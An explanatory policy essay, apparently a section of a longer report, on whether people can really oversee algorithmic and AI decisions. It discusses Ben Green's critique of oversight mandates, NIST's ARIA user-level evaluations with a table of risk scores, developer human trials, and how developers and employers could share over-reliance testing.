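Governments also write rules for the software their own officials use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies on human oversight. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, sorted decisions into four levels by likely impact and required a person to make the final decision at the top two. A Washington State law on facial recognition required trained reviewers with the authority to change a decision.

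Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the checking such policies expect of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies lead agencies to adopt faulty or controversial software with a false sense of security.

The second flaw means that weak oversight can do more harm than none. Suppose a benefits agency is considering software that would wrongly stop 500 of every 10,000 payments. The agency would never let it run alone, but it expects caseworkers to catch 90% of the mistakes, which would leave 50. If they catch only 40%, 300 people lose money they are owed. Without the promise of human review, the agency wouldn't have bought the software, and none of these people would have lost money because of it. When the people affected complain, the supplier can say that a caseworker made the final decision, and the agency can blame the caseworker.

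Working conditions may make the promise even less realistic. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that justification for public review and approval. The benefits agency could get this evidence by testing the workflow with its own caseworkers. Such a test would probably have shown that they catch far fewer than 90% of the mistakes.

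One good reply to Green is that officials know things the software doesn't. A caseworker may have learned on the phone that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital, while a rigid rule would stop her payment anyway. A test that gives caseworkers only the software's data would miss this advantage of human discretion. But the same caseworker may overrule good advice because a claimant sounded evasive. A fair test would include the phone call and count how often it led to a better decision and how often to a worse one.

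Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. Someone who loses a benefit needs an official who can explain the decision, hear an appeal and correct a mistake, even if the software is more accurate. That is a good reason to have a named decision-maker, but that person may not catch errors. It would also be unfair to hold a caseworker solely responsible for advice she had four minutes to check. The manager who chose the software and set the caseload should answer for those choices.

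Better design may also fix poor oversight. Doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, and Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions made people accept fewer wrong suggestions. These results weaken any general claim that people can't oversee AI, but not Green's demand for evidence. Other plausible remedies, such as general warnings, seem to do very little, and an agency can't know in advance whether the remedy it has chosen will work.

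A more awkward problem for Green is that caseworkers also make mistakes without software. If an agency has to prove that a new system is safe but never has to test its current process, it may keep using a worse process for years while it gathers the proof. The agency should therefore test both on the same cases. Public approval can help the agency decide how many wrongly stopped payments to accept for each fraud prevented, but it can't establish which process is more accurate.

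### NIST's tests with ordinary users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to include users in its evaluations of AI. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing for NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Evaluators send the system a fixed set of prompts, human testers try to make it break its rules, and other people use it as they normally would. Mark Przybocki of NIST said in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* (GovCIO Media & Research) that human testers can reveal previously unknown effects.

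*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan a meal around someone's diet, or plan a trip. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. For instance, the plot twists represented private or dangerous information, and the trip planning tested whether an application would confidently state something false.

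Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the two into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning greater risk. It published three examples:

| | Application A, trips | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Testers trying to break the rules | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
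| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task. Within each column, scores varied considerably with the kind of test. The meal planner scored much worse on the fixed prompts than in ordinary use, while the television guide scored better on them. The fixed prompts for meals were tricky (one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better"), which may explain some of the gap. The levels also used partly different questions, so the scores don't isolate the effect of having a real user.

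The overall score in each example is the worst of the three separate scores. This is a sensible precaution if any of the three can reveal a serious fault, but good results with users then can't make up for bad results on the prompts. A developer that wants to know how people cope with a flawed model has to look at the separate scores.

In ARIA's questionnaires, ordinary users also rated how far they agreed with "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application". These answers measure attitudes and don't feed into the example scores. Users also rated how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the trip, which is closer to reliance but still only an intention. NIST could roughly measure over-reliance with the same kind of data by taking the conversations in which annotators found that a meal broke the user's dietary restrictions and counting how many of those users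 planned to cook it.

The results don't certify any product. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme isn't designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes.

### What developers' trials with people measure

AI developers run studies with human participants. OpenAI worked with Penda Health on the study of AI Consult in Kenya, and Anthropic has published how often people approve its coding agent's requests and how often they interrupt it. An employer can learn more about real use from either of these than from a benchmark. But neither the error rates from Kenya nor Anthropic's approval rate measures over-reliance.

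Developers have also used human trials to study misuse and persuasion. In a trial published in 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students tasks related to creating a biological threat. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference could have been due to chance. The same year, Anthropic asked people how strongly they agreed with a claim, showed them an argument written by a person or by one of its models, and then asked again.

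These models are now old, but the methods would suit a study of over-reliance. OpenAI's trial had a control group without the model, and Anthropic's trial recorded a first answer and a final one. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need questions with known answers and a model that gets some of them wrong.

A misuse trial can't simply replace a reliance trial, because it measures how much a capable model helps people who want to do harm, while a reliance trial measures whether well-meaning people make mistakes by following the model. A model that gives fewer wrong answers could therefore look more dangerous in a misuse trial and safer in a reliance trial.

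Developers also have a practical reason to treat misuse and over-reliance differently. They can reasonably decide whether to release a model by asking what one determined person could do with it. Over-reliance depends much more on the workplace, so a result from software engineers in California may be a poor guide to how caseworkers in Ottawa would use the same model.

### Who can run which test?

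The developer can keep one version of the model running throughout a test, find mistakes the model really makes, and compare an old version with a new one. It can also recruit enough people for a reliable result. But the developer doesn't know how many cases each caseworker handles, who else sees the alert, or how long it takes to reject a recommendation.

The employer knows all this but usually has too few people for such a test. The bank's test needed about 100 analysts, and a clinic with eight doctors would have to join with about 12 similar clinics to reach that number. The clinic may also be unable to plant an error because the software's interface doesn't allow it, and the supplier may update the model halfway through the test.

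A sensible division of work would have the developer, or the company that builds the product, run the larger trial at several workplaces and report how often people accepted right and wrong advice, along with their caseload and the time they had. Each employer would then run the model on its own cases without showing staff the output, and do a smaller test to find problems specific to its staff, such as a confusing handover or a quota that makes checking impossible. A test with eight doctors is too small to establish an error rate, but it can reveal that nobody notices a warning on the second screen.

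Under the AI Act, a provider could include a local test, with planted cases and an answer key, in its instructions to deployers. Article 14 lets providers build some oversight measures into a system and leave others for deployers to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. Few providers will volunteer to make their product harder to adopt, so regulators or large customers may have to request the test.

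Official guides could help employers plan their part. In August 2026, NIST published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). In September, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. But employers still have to get access to the model from their supplier, ideally in the contract, along with usable logs, a way to insert planted cases and notice before the model changes.
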